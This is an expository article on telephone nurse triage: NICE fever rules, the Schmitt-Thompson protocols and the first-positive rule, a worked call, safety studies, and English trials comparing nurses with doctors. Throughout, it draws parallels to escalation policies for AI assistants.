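# Telephone nurse triage protocols as a model for AI escalation policies

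## How telephone nurse triage works and why it bears on AI assistants

Telephone triage means deciding by phone how urgently a caller needs care and from whom. Nurses do most of this work, on advice lines run by hospitals, insurers and national health services. They usually work through written questions on a screen, and each call ends in one of a few outcomes, ranging from an ambulance to advice on self-care at home.

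Suppose a father rings a nurse triage line at eleven at night. His ten-month-old daughter has a temperature of 39.4°C, and he wants to know whether to take her to hospital. The nurse cannot see the child, so she asks whether the girl wakes easily, how she is breathing, whether she has a rash and how much she has drunk. He says she wakes and smiles at him, breathes normally and has no rash, but looks pale to him and has taken only half her usual milk. The nurse has to decide from these answers whether the girl needs to see a doctor tonight, tomorrow or not at all.

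A written rule can settle part of that decision. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, sorts the signs of illness in a feverish child under five into red, amber and green. A child with any red feature, such as grunting or a rash that does not fade under pressure, must see a clinician in person within two hours, or sooner if the illness looks immediately life-threatening. A child with only green features can stay at home. An amber child needs a face-to-face assessment, and the clinician on the phone judges how urgent it is. Pallor that a parent reports and poor feeding in an infant are both amber, so somebody must examine this girl. If she were ten weeks old, a temperature of 38°C would be a red feature by itself, and the two-hour limit would apply however well she seemed. At ten months even 39.4°C proves little, and NICE advises clinicians not to identify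 serious illness from the height of the temperature alone in children over six months.

### What the nurse has to work with

Clinicians on the telephone cannot see signs such as paleness and sweating, according to *Telephone consultation for medical emergencies*, although a careful listener may still hear the long pauses of someone short of breath or the rapid speech of someone anxious. Haimi and Wheeler (2024), in *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, add that callers give incomplete or inaccurate information, that the clinician often does not know the patient, and that a typical call lasts between two and ten minutes. Even good physicians leave out important questions unless something prompts them, as *Teleconsultation in children with abdominal pain* reports, and it is easier to recognise an emergency than to rule one out.

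The prompt comes from a *protocol*, a written set of questions for one complaint, such as fever or chest pain, with the outcome that follows from each answer. Typically the questions run from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the outcome. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telephone Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2019) describes the protocols that many American call centres use as "decision-support tools". They cover the whole call, from collecting information to giving advice.

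A *red flag* is a symptom or circumstance that requires urgent care regardless of other details, like the fever in the ten-week-old. The *disposition* is the level of care the nurse recommends at the end of the call: ambulance, emergency department, appointment or home care. *Decision support software* is a program that presents the protocol and proposes a disposition.

An *override* is a decision by the person or system in charge to depart from the protocol's disposition. For instance, a nurse who hears a weak cry in the background might send an ambulance even though the father's answers pointed to an appointment. An override can also direct the caller to less urgent care. *Safety-netting* means telling the caller which changes to watch for, what to do if they occur, and by when to seek help again. The nurse might tell the father to ring back at once if his daughter becomes hard to wake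 or develops a rash.

Rules and judgment are less separate than these definitions suggest. One of NICE's red features is that the child "appears ill to a healthcare professional", so an expert's impression triggers a fixed consequence.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A nurse can *under-triage* a call by assigning less urgent care than the case needs, or *over-triage* it by assigning more urgent care than it needs. If 50 of 1,000 calls are true emergencies, an advice line that flags 80% of the emergencies and 10% of the other calls will miss 10 emergencies and flag 95 calls that aren't emergencies.

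| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an emergency | 40 caught | 95 false alarms (over-triage) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 missed (under-triage) | 855 correctly not flagged | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true emergencies that the line flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Even with 90% specificity, the line raises more than two false alarms for every emergency it catches, because ordinary calls are so much more common. If only 5 of the 1,000 callers had an emergency, the same line would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and precision would drop to 4%. The same effect lowers precision in any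 service that hears from many healthy people and few sick ones.

The triage line could catch more emergencies by flagging calls on weaker signs. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 96% and lowers specificity to 80%. The line would then catch 48 emergencies and raise 190 false alarms, which is about twelve more false alarms for each of the eight additional emergencies caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how missed emergencies and false alarms each affect people.

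Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, explain that under-triage delays treatment while the illness may be getting worse. Over-triage uses up scarce staff and beds, and can harm patients directly through unnecessary tests and treatments. The harm from over-triage is usually smaller and easier to reverse, so medical bodies tolerate more of it. For injured patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested tolerating 5% under-triage but 25 to 35% over-triage. Those figures do not transfer directly to a phone line, because they come from emergency care, where a quick scan can show that a patient is less badly hurt than they looked.

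Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that policies for stroke, sepsis and heart attack also accept false alarms on purpose. They argue that no single weighting of false alarms against missed emergencies is right everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones. Two clinicians can agree on how likely an emergency is and still give different advice because they disagree about how bad each error would be.

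### From informal advice to national lines

Doctors began giving advice by telephone almost as soon as they had telephones. In 1879, according to *Telemedicine and AI-supported diagnostics in the daily routine of visceral medicine*, an American doctor apparently had a mother hold the receiver to her coughing child's chest so he could listen. In the 1970s, clinicians still gave phone advice informally from offices, clinics and emergency departments. The push to organise it was partly financial. Haimi and Wheeler trace the interest to health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also provide care, which realised they could save money by keeping appointments for the sickest patients. That motive remains, and the same review lists pressure on clinicians to act as gatekeepers among the current risks of the work.

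Written protocols came largely from practising clinicians. Barton Schmitt, a paediatrician in Denver, told DeHaan, editor of the trade magazine *AnswerStat*, in 2003 that he began working on them in 1973 while running an urgent care centre for children. By 1978 his book covered more than 180 topics, but the leading medical publishers all turned it down, mainly because they thought it "heresy" that nurses should triage calls. A comparison from the same period by Perrin and Goodman, which Haimi and Wheeler describe, found nurse practitioners as safe and proficient on the phone as paediatricians, though slightly slower. Little, Brown published Schmitt's book in 1980, and he began work on a software version in 1994. By 2003 more than 400 call centres used his protocols.

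His own call centre in Denver took about 123,000 calls in 2002. Among callers who wanted more than information, nurses advised home care for half, a visit within 24 hours for 30%, and a visit that same evening or weekend for 20%. About one call in 88 led to a hospital admission. This shows how few very sick children a nurse hears about in a week of calls, but it doesn't mean that most of the urgent visits were mistakes, because a child can need urgent care without needing admission.

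Protocols and software turned telephone triage into a formal specialty during the 1990s, according to *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* (Haimi, 2026), and governments then adopted it. England's NHS Direct, a 24-hour nurse-led line, began in 1998 and was taking over 5 million calls a year by 2009, according to *A cost-minimisation study of 1,001 NHS Direct users*. Wales followed in 2000 with a service in which nurses used decision software to direct callers to emergency care, primary care or self-care. *Barriers and facilitators to using NHS Direct* reports that the NHS introduced a replacement number, 111, in 2010 and extended it across the country in 2013. Sweden's regions joined the 1177 line between 2003 and 2013. *Giving advice to callers with mental illness* reports that about 1,300 nurses there answer 4.5 million calls a year, and that their employers expect each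 of them to handle and document six to eight calls an hour. That gives a nurse an average of ten minutes or less to question the caller, choose a disposition and document the call.

### Written rules or learned judgment

When a user tells an AI assistant that her chest has felt tight for an hour, or that she no longer wants to live, the assistant faces the same decision as a triage nurse. It can direct her to urgent help, suggest an appointment, or carry on with the conversation. It usually has less information than a nurse, because it can't hear breathlessness or a tremor in text and the user may have mentioned the symptom in passing, without asking for triage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's public document about how its models should behave, acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on the current interaction and rarely knows the user's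 full situation.

An assistant's *escalation policy* is the set of rules for when it must direct a user to urgent help or hand the case to a human. The developer can write these rules out in detail and have them applied by a *rule engine*, ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input. The developer can also leave the decision to *learned judgment*, in which the model decides based on its training and no written rule fixes the outcome. Most real designs combine the two, and people disagree about the proportion.

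Supporters of rules argue that they make behaviour predictable and let people inspect and correct it. OpenAI argues that publishing a rule lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a choice, and prevents the company from changing the policy without changing the text. It adds that more intelligent models still need rules, because how much weight to give each kind of harm is a question of values, and greater intelligence does not give a model the right values.

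Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. Two trainee clinical psychologists decided on four checks for a mental-health chatbot's replies, one of which requires any reply to a person in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the conversation, and a text search answers a sixteenth, whether the American emergency or suicide-line number appears. Fixed rules then turn the sixteen facts into a verdict. The team checked the rules by computer against all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. Anyone who disputes a verdict can look up the rule and the fact behind it.

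For comparison, the team gave the same model the text of the rules and had it judge the replies directly. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the model marked 55 as lacking one. When asked separately whether those 55 contained a resource, it answered yes for 54. The model could find the resource but failed to use that information when applying the rules, an error a rule engine cannot make.

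The same experiment also showed drawbacks of the rule-based system. Measured against the clinicians' own labels, its false crisis alarm rate was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the model judging directly. The rule-based system treats any uncertain sign of crisis as present, which makes alarms more likely. Its audit trail is also limited, because the rules can be fully checked but the facts they use come from a model's learned judgment about the conversation. When the team revised the system, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0% on 500 test prompts that most safety filters had judged harmless. Only a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks came from the changed rules, and the rest came from new wording in the instructions to the model that extracts the facts.

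The main argument for judgment is that nobody can write down every case in advance. OpenAI concedes this about its own document, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on skills that can't be reduced to rules, such as expressing uncertainty well and keeping track of what a person is trying to do. Haimi and Wheeler found something similar when they interviewed 15 Israeli physicians who worked on a paediatric phone line. Many used protocols for set situations, such as a head injury in a baby under six months, and many also relied on intuition, for example about whether a parent had understood the instructions.

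Current models are good at distinguishing emergencies from other cases. Yamin and colleagues asked several models how likely it was that the patient in each of 576 *vignettes*, short written cases for testing people or systems, needed emergency care. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models assigned the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. The problem arose when the models turned probabilities into advice. A model with no instructions about priorities still acts as if a missed emergency were as bad as some number of false alarms. That number varied widely between models and even between settings of the same model, and clinicians could not easily have predicted it. When the researchers stated in plain words how much worse one error was than the other, the more capable models shifted their advice in the right direction, though some shifted less than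 instructed.

A sentence of that kind is a written rule for a decision that otherwise rests on learned judgment. NICE's fever guideline combines rules and judgment differently, setting a fixed time limit for red features and leaving the timing for amber ones to discretion. Someone designing an escalation policy has to decide what to fix by rule, what to leave to judgment, and who may override a rule when it seems to give the wrong answer.

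## Schmitt-Thompson protocols: from the first question to the advice

The protocols that Barton Schmitt began writing in Denver cover children. In 2000 he teamed up with David Thompson, an emergency physician who writes a matching set for adults. Schmitt told DeHaan that they follow more than 100 drafting rules so that nurses find the same layout, dispositions and logic in both sets.

Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content produces both sets of protocols and supplies them to vendors of call-centre software. Most public information about how the protocols work comes from the company, which has a commercial interest in describing them favourably. According to its sales page, *Gold-Standard Nurse Telehealth Triage Guidelines*, the company serves 95% of the medical call centres in North America.

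### Versions and yearly review

Each set has an office-hours and an after-hours version. Both use the same criteria for calling an ambulance and differ mainly in where they direct other callers. At night, the nurse's main options are to send a sick child to the emergency department or have the family wait until the doctor's office opens, so the after-hours version favours waiting whenever it is safe. Schmitt told DeHaan that about half of callers came into the office under the daytime version, compared with the fifth whom nurses sent in after hours.

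The office-hours edition has 265 paediatric and 268 adult protocols (Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide*, 2026). The after-hours sets are larger. *Everything you wanted to know about the Pediatric Call Center* (Seckinger, Klingel and Kaleugher, 2026) reports 355 protocols for children. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses 314 after-hours protocols for adults and has a language model answer their questions.

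Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content says its office-hours protocols cover more than 98% of medical calls. A year earlier, its *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide 2025* (2025) put the figure at more than 95%. The company added only seven protocols in between, so both figures are probably rough.

The company updates the protocols every year, usually in April for the after-hours version and July for the office-hours version. It also issues urgent changes between releases, as it did several times when COVID-19 emerged, according to Book, Feirer and Maynard's *Tips for Reviewing and Implementing STCC Annual Telehealth Updates* (2026). The changes are based on new research, feedback from nurses and doctors, expert review and analysis of outcomes, according to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Schmitt Pediatric Guidelines' *After Hours Peds Reviewers*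 (2024) names the reviewers of the paediatric after-hours set, who include nurses at hospital call centres in Cincinnati, St. Louis and Texas.

Each release includes marked-up copies that show every change, sorted into major and minor. Moving a question to a different disposition is a major change, while reordering questions within one disposition is minor because it can't alter the level of care a caller receives. At most call centres, the medical director or other leaders review the year's changes before approving them, although some centres start using the new version during the review.

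The company estimates that 10 to 20% of centres also make their own changes. A rural centre, for instance, may have no urgent care clinic to send people to. The company discourages small local changes because each centre has to reconcile them with the new edition every year, which can introduce mistakes.

### Choosing the protocol

The nurse starts with an open question about the main symptom and tries to identify the most serious symptom within a minute. If the call sounds like an emergency, she takes the caller's details only after triage and first aid. Otherwise she asks briefly about chronic illness, medicines and recent hospital visits, then types a search word and chooses from the protocols that come up.

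Most protocols cover a symptom, such as cough or vomiting. Others cover a chronic disease that a clinician has already diagnosed, or a common illness that most adults can recognise, such as lice. A disease protocol lists the disease's defining symptoms, and the nurse uses it only if the caller's description matches them. For example, a parent who rings about "chickenpox" must describe matching symptoms before the nurse uses the chickenpox protocol.

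When a patient has several symptoms, the nurse picks the most serious. If none is serious, she picks the one most likely to need a visit, such as an earache rather than a cold. Fever is an exception. If the caller is most worried about a fever but the patient has other symptoms, the nurse starts with the caller's second concern, because every protocol for an illness that may involve fever already includes fever questions. In 5 to 10% of calls the symptoms are unrelated, such as a cough and a toothache, so the nurse works through two protocols and gives the more urgent disposition.

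Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content warns that using the wrong protocol can cause serious triage errors. A nurse can answer every question correctly and still miss an emergency if the question that would have caught it is in another protocol. The protocols therefore link to more appropriate ones just after the questions about life-threatening emergencies. In the children's fever protocol, a seizure leads to the protocol for seizures with fever, and a fever that began within 24 hours of a vaccination leads to the one for vaccine reactions.

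Each protocol also has *initial assessment questions*, which help the nurse get an accurate picture of the illness. They always cover how severe the symptom is and how long it has lasted. The nurse doesn't have to ask all of them, and an experienced nurse may need them only for an unfamiliar complaint.

### Triage questions and the first-positive rule

The *triage assessment questions* decide the disposition. They are grouped by disposition, in order from calling an ambulance down to home care. Under the *first-positive rule*, the nurse can stop at the first "yes", because every remaining question leads to equally or less urgent care.

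Within a group, the nurse may ask the questions in any order and skip those the caller has already answered, but she must know the answer to every question before moving down to the next group. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's newsletter *Critical Thinking in Telehealth Triage* (2023) also tells nurses not to give advice before they finish triage, and to avoid leading questions such as "You aren't having trouble breathing, right?" A false "no" near the top of the list is dangerous because the nurse then moves on to questions that lead to less urgent care.

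Many questions depend on how a symptom began and how long it has lasted. The adult protocols advise calling an ambulance for numbness on one side of the body that came on suddenly and is still present. They advise an immediate office visit for weakness on one side that developed over days or weeks. A woman with mild to moderate abdominal pain that has been constant for more than two hours is told to go now to an emergency department or urgent care clinic, or to the office if the practice's policy allows it. If she has had mild cramps that come and go for more than 48 hours, she is told to make an appointment for the same day or the next.

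A single question can combine several conditions with an exception. Janiszewski and colleagues give an example about blood in vomit. The answer is yes if the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material that looks like coffee grounds, unless the blood was just a few red streaks that appeared only once.

| Vomiting? | Red blood or black material? | Only a few red streaks, once? | Answer to the question |
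|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No |
| Yes | No | – | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Without the exception, a few streaks of blood on one occasion would lead to the same disposition as repeated bleeding. The exception only changes this one answer to "no", and the nurse continues to the remaining questions, any of which may still send the patient to a doctor. If the reply is "I didn't look", she has to treat the question as unanswered, because she needs to know the answer before she can move down a level.

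The first-positive rule doesn't add up weak signs, so three symptoms that each fall just short of a "yes" count for no more than one. The company leaves such cases to the nurse, who may choose more urgent care when a patient has several moderately serious symptoms.

### Advice and call-back instructions

Once the nurse has a disposition, she gives *care advice*. Someone on the way to hospital gets at most advice on first aid or pain relief, since a long explanation would delay the journey. People who will stay at home or have a later appointment get more, but the company suggests choosing only two or three items from the protocol's list because callers forget long instructions. The advice is in everyday language that a nurse can read aloud, and it often begins with reassurance. She may ask the caller to repeat it in their own words.

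The call ends with safety-netting, which the company terms "call-back instructions". For a child's sore throat, the parent should ring again if it is the main symptom and lasts more than 48 hours, if it comes with a cold and lasts more than five days, if a fever lasts more than three days, or if the child gets worse. The company doesn't try to cover every possible complication, which it says would be impossible and would frighten callers. At a minimum, the nurse should tell the caller to ring back if the patient gets worse and make sure the caller knows how to recognise that.

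### A worked call

Suppose a mother calls her doctor's office at ten in the morning. Her nine-year-old son has had a fever since last night, and his head hurts. She is most worried about the fever, so the nurse goes to her second concern and opens the headache protocol. The questions below come from a short version for doctors' offices that Schmitt published in *Calls about sick children* in 1998. It starts with the link to another protocol, whereas current versions start with the ambulance questions.

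| Disposition | Question | What the nurse learns |
|---|---|---|
| Use another protocol | Did the headache follow a head injury in the last 48 hours? | No |
| Ambulance | Is he difficult to wake? | No, he is watching television |
| See immediately, in the emergency department or office | Is he confused or weak, or does he have slurred speech or blurred or double vision? | No |
| | Does he have a stiff neck? | No, he can put his chin on his chest |
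| | Does he sound very sick or weak to the nurse? | No, she can hear him arguing with his sister |
| See immediately, in the office | Is the headache severe, with fever? | He has a fever, but the headache is mild |
| | Is the headache severe, with vomiting? (Exception: previous migraines) | No vomiting |
| See today | Does the parent want him seen? | She will do whatever the nurse thinks best |
| | Has he had a sore throat for more than 24 hours? | Yes, for two days |

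The nurse stops at the sore throat and books an appointment that afternoon for a doctor to check for strep throat. She doesn't ask about sinus pain or how long the headache has lasted, because neither answer could make the visit more urgent. The mother hadn't thought the sore throat worth mentioning, and the nurse found out about it only because it was on the list. She suggests pain medicine in the meantime and asks the mother to ring back if he gets worse.

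Other answers would have led to different advice. If the mother had called the headache severe, the boy would have needed to be seen immediately. If his throat had been sore only since breakfast and the remaining answers were all "no", he would have stayed at home. The rule specifies exactly what to do about a severe headache with fever, but the mother and the nurse have to decide together whether this headache is severe.

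Some protocols narrow that gap with severity scales. The scale for breathing difficulty is based on the child's speech, which the nurse can hear for herself. A child who speaks normally in sentences has mild trouble, one who speaks in phrases has moderate trouble, and one who can say only single words has severe trouble.

### What a reviewer could reconstruct

Schmitt recommends a brief record. For this call it might read: age nine; fever since last night, headache, sore throat for two days; headache protocol; see today; pain medicine and dose; call back if worse; parent agrees. The record leaves out stiff neck, vomiting and other symptoms the boy didn't have, because the protocol's name implies those negative findings. A nurse working without a protocol would have to write down the important ones.

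A reviewer with a copy of the protocol could check the disposition by working backwards. A sore throat for two days leads to "see today", so the disposition is correct if the answer to every question above that level was "no". The reviewer could also see that the patient had a fever and ask whether the headache was severe, because a severe headache would have changed the outcome. The reviewer needs the edition in force on the day of the call, because a yearly update may have moved a question to a different level.

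The record can't show whether the nurse asked about the boy's neck, or how she worded the question. The entry is blank whether she skipped the question or the mother answered "no". Schmitt claims that naming the protocol can confirm that the nurse asked the standard questions, but this is too strong, because the name shows only which questions she was supposed to ask. A recording shows what she asked and how. Schmitt told DeHaan that his call centre records every call, and that after any under-referral (his term for under-triage) the staff listen to the recording as part of a full review.

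Managers use such reviews to assess nurses as well as individual calls. In *Call Center Metrics for Meeting the Quadruple Aims*, Schmitt (2018) sets two targets for a call centre. Nurses should choose the correct protocol in at least 95% of reviewed calls and reach the correct disposition in at least 95%.

### The nurse's own judgment

Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content expects nurses to use clinical judgment alongside its protocols. A nurse may *upgrade* a disposition, recommending more urgent care than the protocol does, for reasons such as a complicated medical history or a long journey to the nearest hospital. The company calls this medically safe. It discourages *downgrading* to less urgent care, says a nurse generally should not do so on her own, and warns of possible legal consequences.

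Part of the nurse's judgment is built into the questions. In the children's COVID-19 protocol in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Main Changes* (2021), the ambulance questions cover five specific signs, such as blue lips, and then whether the call sounds to the nurse like a life-threatening emergency. Further down, a child who sounds very sick or weak to her needs to be seen now, and a child she thinks a doctor should examine gets an appointment within three days. Her impression counts as a "yes" at each of these levels, so it can make care more urgent but never less.

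The nurse should also arrange a visit if a parent insists on one, partly because a bad outcome would be hard to defend if she had refused. Two calls within 12 hours about the same or a worsening condition should concern her, and a patient who calls three times about the same problem should be seen. Repeat calls mean that either the advice hasn't reassured the caller or the patient is sicker than the description suggested.

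This asymmetry fits the usual view that a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit. It also increases the number of visits, and Schmitt's 2018 targets include a check on that. Paediatric after-hours centres send 20 to 25% of patients to urgent care on average, and he advises managers to review at least 20 calls by any nurse whose rate exceeds 35%. So a nurse can upgrade any single call without permission, but a manager will review her calls if she upgrades much more often than her colleagues.

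When a call is downgraded, a doctor does it. *Reducing after-hours referrals* (Kempe, 2000) reports that a third of the practices using the Denver call centre had a physician re-triage the calls that nurses judged urgent. Schmitt, who ran the call centre, says this second triage can halve emergency referrals and calls it the most powerful way to reduce unnecessary ones.

*Outcomes associated with pediatric after-hours care by call centers* (2003), a study of four children's hospital call centres, supports the same conclusion. When a physician reviewed calls that nurses had judged urgent, the odds of an urgent visit were 42% lower than when nurses referred the child directly.

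### Safety evidence from American children's call centres

Poole (1993), in *After-Hours Telephone Coverage*, reviewed four years of records from a Denver service in which nurses followed standard protocols on behalf of 92 paediatricians. The nurses handled 107,938 calls without an adverse clinical outcome, and made minor errors in using the protocols in one call out of 1,450. Schmitt was one of Poole's co-authors. The review relied on the programme's own records, so it could have missed adverse outcomes that families or doctors never reported.

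In 2003, Schmitt gave DeHaan a ratio of one admission per 88 calls. The same ratio appears in Poole's study, so it may describe the years Poole studied, before 2003.

The four-centre study looked for missed cases more actively. Researchers took a random sample of calls from the late summer and autumn of 1999 and telephoned the families three to seven days later, completing 1,561 surveys. When a child had received a non-urgent disposition and was then admitted to hospital within 24 hours, an expert panel listened to the recording. The study estimated that one in 481 calls involved an under-referral followed by admission. Because there were so few such cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between one in 1,538 and one in 152.

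*Pediatric call centers fast track urgent care*, a Contemporary Pediatrics article that Schmitt co-wrote, describes a larger review that found a similar rate. Investigators affiliated with Children's Hospital Colorado examined more than 32,000 calls from 1999 to 2003. No child died within a week of the call, and one call in 599 was a possible under-referral followed by a hospital stay.

These rates look low partly because few of the children were seriously ill. A line that told every caller to stay at home would also be right about most of them. A more informative measure is the share of children who turned out to need hospital care whom the nurses had judged non-urgent. At one children's hospital, 5.2% of the children admitted for the same illness within 24 hours of a call to its call centre had received a non-urgent disposition. That would imply a sensitivity of about 95%, if admission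 is a fair sign that a child needed urgent care.

Admission is an imperfect sign of under-referral, because a child can be fairly well during the call and get worse overnight. The admitted children whom nurses had judged non-urgent often had croup, asthma, bronchiolitis or gastroenteritis. They stayed in hospital for 1.6 days on average, compared with 2.8 days for the children nurses had sent in, which suggests that many were less ill. Schmitt counts a case as a proven under-referral only if the child already had serious symptoms during the call.

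*Implementation of After-Hours Nurse Line in an Academic Pediatric Endocrinology Practice* (Choudhary, Adhikari and White, 2023) reports a more independent result from a children's hospital in Dallas, where the team added its own diabetes protocols to Schmitt's. Nurses handled 70% of calls without a physician, and no patient they advised to stay home later needed an emergency visit or a hospital stay.

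None of these studies compared nurses who used the protocols with nurses who worked without them. They are good evidence that trained nurses with protocols rarely miss a seriously ill child, but they don't show how much of that is due to the written questions and how much to the nurses' own skill.

The evidence on over-triage is less favourable. In Poole's study, 78% of the children nurses sent in after hours had a condition that needed care at that time. The other 22% amount to about four in every 100 calls, since nurses sent in only a fifth of callers. Schmitt sets a stricter target. He aims for no under-referrals, accepts that this requires some unnecessary referrals, and wants those to make up no more than 10% of the patients nurses send to the emergency department. The *Contemporary Pediatrics* article cites a study that just meets this target, in which emergency physicians agreed with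 90% of the nurses' referrals.

*Evaluation of an after-hours call center* (2014) found that a third of children's unnecessary visits to an emergency department came from referrals by a nurse triage line, and recommended a review of the line's algorithms. That share doesn't show how often the line was wrong to send a child in, which also depends on how many of the children it sent needed to go.

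## Nurses with software compared with doctors: trials in England and recorded calls in Denmark

Two large English trials and a Danish study of recorded calls compared nurses with doctors, which the American safety studies did not do. In one English trial, nurses halved the number of calls doctors had to handle. In the other, triage by nurses raised patients' total contacts with the health service by almost half.

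### A year of evenings and weekends in Wiltshire

In 1997, a group of 55 general practitioners (family doctors) shared evening and weekend duty for about 97,000 registered patients in and around Salisbury in Wiltshire, England. Normally a receptionist took the caller's details and passed them to the doctor on duty, who was often out in a car. *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation* (Lattimer, George and colleagues, 1998) tested what happened when an experienced nurse spoke to the caller first.

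The researchers randomized sessions instead of callers. They divided the year into 26 two-week blocks and paired the matching sessions in each block, such as the two Tuesday evenings. A whole weekend counted as one session. They used the random number generator on a pocket calculator to choose which session in each pair would have nurses. Doctors chose their shifts without knowing which ones had nurses. In her doctoral thesis on the trial, *A randomised controlled trial of nurse telephone triage*, Lattimer (1998) recalls that the first thing doctors usually asked on arrival was whether nurses were working that night.

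Six nurses, each trained for six weeks, worked two to a shift with a program called TAS (telephone advice system). *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021), a review, describes TAS as software that offers options and lets the nurse choose the disposition. Other programs of the period worked out the disposition themselves. The Wiltshire nurses therefore had more freedom than a nurse who follows the first-positive rule, but they did have a few fixed rules. Calls about babies under one always went to a doctor, as did most second calls about the same patient on the same day, and any caller could ask for a doctor. TAS was unavailable for 122 of the 1,352 hours that nurses worked (9%) because its link to the call-recording system kept failing.

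| | Doctors only | Nurses first |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7,308 | 7,184 |
| Nurse advice alone | – | 3,581 |
| Telephone advice from a doctor | 3,629 | 1,109 |
| Patient went to the primary care centre | 1,934 | 1,177 |
| Doctor visited at home | 1,745 | 1,317 |
| Deaths within seven days | 67 | 58 |
| Emergency hospital admissions within 24 hours | 440 | 375 |
| Emergency hospital admissions within three days | 507 | 428 |
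| Emergency department visits within three days | 398 | 412 |

Nurses closed 49.8% of calls without a doctor. Many of those calls would otherwise have ended with telephone advice from a doctor, but home visits also fell by 23% and visits to the primary care centre by 38%. Lattimer and colleagues think this is because, without nurse triage, a doctor in a car has only a receptionist's message and may find it easier to drive to the address than to ring back and ask questions.

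### What similar numbers of deaths can show

The trial was an *equivalence trial*. Because no finite trial can prove that two services are exactly equal, the researchers tried to show that nurses were not worse than doctors by more than a set margin. They chose deaths within seven days as the main outcome. The upper limit was 125% of the deaths in the doctors-only sessions, or 83 deaths after a small adjustment for the number of calls. The nurse sessions had 58 deaths. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 75, still under the limit.

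That makes a disaster very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. About nine in every 1,000 calls to the doctors-only service were followed by a death within a week, and Lattimer calculates that the nurse service could at worst have added about two more. In a service that took a million similar calls a year, that increase would mean about 2,000 extra deaths.

Deaths are also an insensitive measure of triage quality, because most of the patients who died would probably have died whoever answered the phone. Their average age was 83, and the researchers counted every death without trying to identify the preventable ones. Some of the calls were only requests for a doctor to certify a death. If better triage could have prevented just 5 of the 67 deaths in the doctors-only arm, and nurses had doubled that number to 10, the total would have risen to 72, and the trial could still have shown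 equivalence.

Hospital admissions were more common, so they are more informative about ordinary calls, but a fall in admissions is ambiguous. The nurses may have prevented unnecessary admissions, or they may have kept sick people at home. The timing favours the first explanation. If nurses had wrongly reassured many seriously ill callers, some of those callers should have reached hospital a day or two late, but between 24 hours and three days after the call there were 53 admissions in the nurse arm and 67 in the doctors-only arm. *Cost analysis of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (Lattimer, Sassi and colleagues, 2000) also reports that the nurse service mainly prevented short stays of one to three days. Even so, according to the trial report, the data cannot show whether some patients got advice from a nurse when they should have been in hospital.

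The choice of margin also affected the conclusion about emergency department visits. The published article used the 125% limit and found equivalence. The thesis analysed the same 412 and 398 visits with a limit of 0.35 percentage points and concluded that equivalence was uncertain, although a difference of 14 visits in a year hardly matters to patients. The 0.35-point limit was strict for emergency department visits, which followed more than 5% of calls, but generous for deaths, because it would have allowed about 50% more of them.

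The nurse service cost £81,237 a year and saved an estimated £94,422 through fewer admissions, but the savings could plausibly have been as low as £3,728. The doctors voted to keep the nurses, even though they paid most of the cost and the hospitals got most of the savings.

### ESTEEM: an extra phone call

*Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger trial, known as ESTEEM, held during ordinary working hours. It covered 42 general practices around Bristol, Exeter, Norwich and Warwick, and 20,990 patients who had rung to ask for a same-day appointment with a doctor. The researchers randomized whole practices. In 13 of them a doctor rang the patient back, usually within an hour or two, and in 15 a nurse did so with decision support software. The other 14 carried on as usual.

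The main outcome was the number of contacts each patient had over the next 28 days with the practice, out-of-hours services, walk-in centres and emergency departments. The triage call counted as a contact. The researchers obtained these records for 16,211 patients.

| Over 28 days | Usual care | Doctor rings back | Nurse rings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
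| Patients with only one contact | about half | 23% | 12% |
| Cost of triage per patient | £0 | £13.01 | £6.83 |
| Cost of other contacts with doctors at the practice | £66.39 | £51.66 | £57.25 |
| Total cost per patient | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |

Contacts rose by 33% with triage by doctors and by 48% with triage by nurses. About 89% of patients in the nurse group received the nurse's call. Not counting that call, the group averaged about 1.9 contacts per patient, the same as in usual care, so overall the nurses' calls did not replace any of the usual contacts. The doctors' calls replaced a few, leaving about 1.7 other contacts per patient.

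Triage reduced face-to-face consultations with doctors by 39% when doctors rang patients back and by 20% when nurses did. Only 8% of patients triaged by a nurse had no further primary care contact or hospital admission during follow-up, compared with 21% of those triaged by a doctor. Practices spent about £9 less per patient on doctors' time in the nurse group, but nearly all of that saving went on the triage calls and extra nurse appointments.

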